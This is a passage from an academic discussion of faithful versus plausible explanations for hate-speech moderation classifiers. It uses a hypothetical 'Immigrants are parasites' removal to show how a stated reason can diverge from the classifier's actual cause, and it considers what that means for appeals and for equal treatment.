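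Liartis and colleagues are close to this position in practice. They want explanations to help users understand why their language may cause harm and to let them contest removals, and their ratings test whether a reason fits the post. An explanation could rate well without being faithful, though they never claim that faithfulness is unnecessary. Jacovi and Goldberg also accept evidence gathered after a decision, as long as the system has verified it and nobody presents it as the cause.

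But they firmly reject persuasion as a goal. In their view, the person who receives an explanation wants to understand the decision, not to be convinced that it was right, so building models to give plausible explanations is an ethical issue. Jain and colleagues argue more practically that without faithful explanations, nobody can know whether a model exploits sensitive features such as gender. Zheng and colleagues add that an explanation should help people understand how a model responds to different inputs, which requires knowing how the explanation was produced.

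Work on hate speech supports the case for knowing what caused a classifier's decision. According to *Reproducibility Report* (2021), Kennedy and colleagues estimated how much each phrase contributed to a classifier's score and found that classifiers reacted too strongly to words such as "black" and "gay". They then changed the training to give these words less weight, which significantly reduced false alarms on news articles that mentioned such groups. A well-written explanation citing dehumanising comparisons would not have led them to that fix.

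### The right removal for a bad reason

Suppose a classifier removes "Immigrants are parasites" only because of the word "Immigrants", but the statement of reasons cites the comparison with parasites. The author appeals. The reviewer finds the comparison in the post and the prohibition in the policy, and rightly upholds the removal. The stated justification is enough for this appeal. A purely causal account, which would have told the author that the word "Immigrants" triggered the removal, would have been more accurate but less useful, because it would not have shown that his post complied with the rule.

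The stated reason doesn't predict the classifier's next decision. Anyone who believed it would expect "Germans are parasites" to be removed and "Immigrants opened a bakery on our street" to stay up, but this classifier keeps the first and removes the second. A judge who gives a reason is expected to apply it to the next similar case or explain the difference, whereas a classifier's explanation doesn't constrain its later decisions. Even courts don't rely on written reasons alone, since a judge with a personal stake in a case has to step aside however sound a judgment she could write.

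Even the correct removal probably wronged someone. If the police stop a speeding driver because of his ethnicity, he has a legitimate complaint even though the speed on the ticket is accurate. The person who wrote the post is in a similar position if the platform leaves the same insult about Germans online. The removal can stand, but he has a complaint about unequal treatment. Nothing in the statement would alert him to it, so someone with access to many decisions has to find the pattern.

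If the label were computed from the fields, the word "Immigrants" could no longer remove a post by itself, because the network would also have to fill in the field for the comparison. To remove the bakery post, it would have to quote words that plainly aren't a dehumanising comparison, and the author could dispute the removal using only the statement. The network could still miss the comparison in the post about Germans, and no explanation would reveal the mistake, because the platform doesn't send statements of reasons for posts it leaves up.
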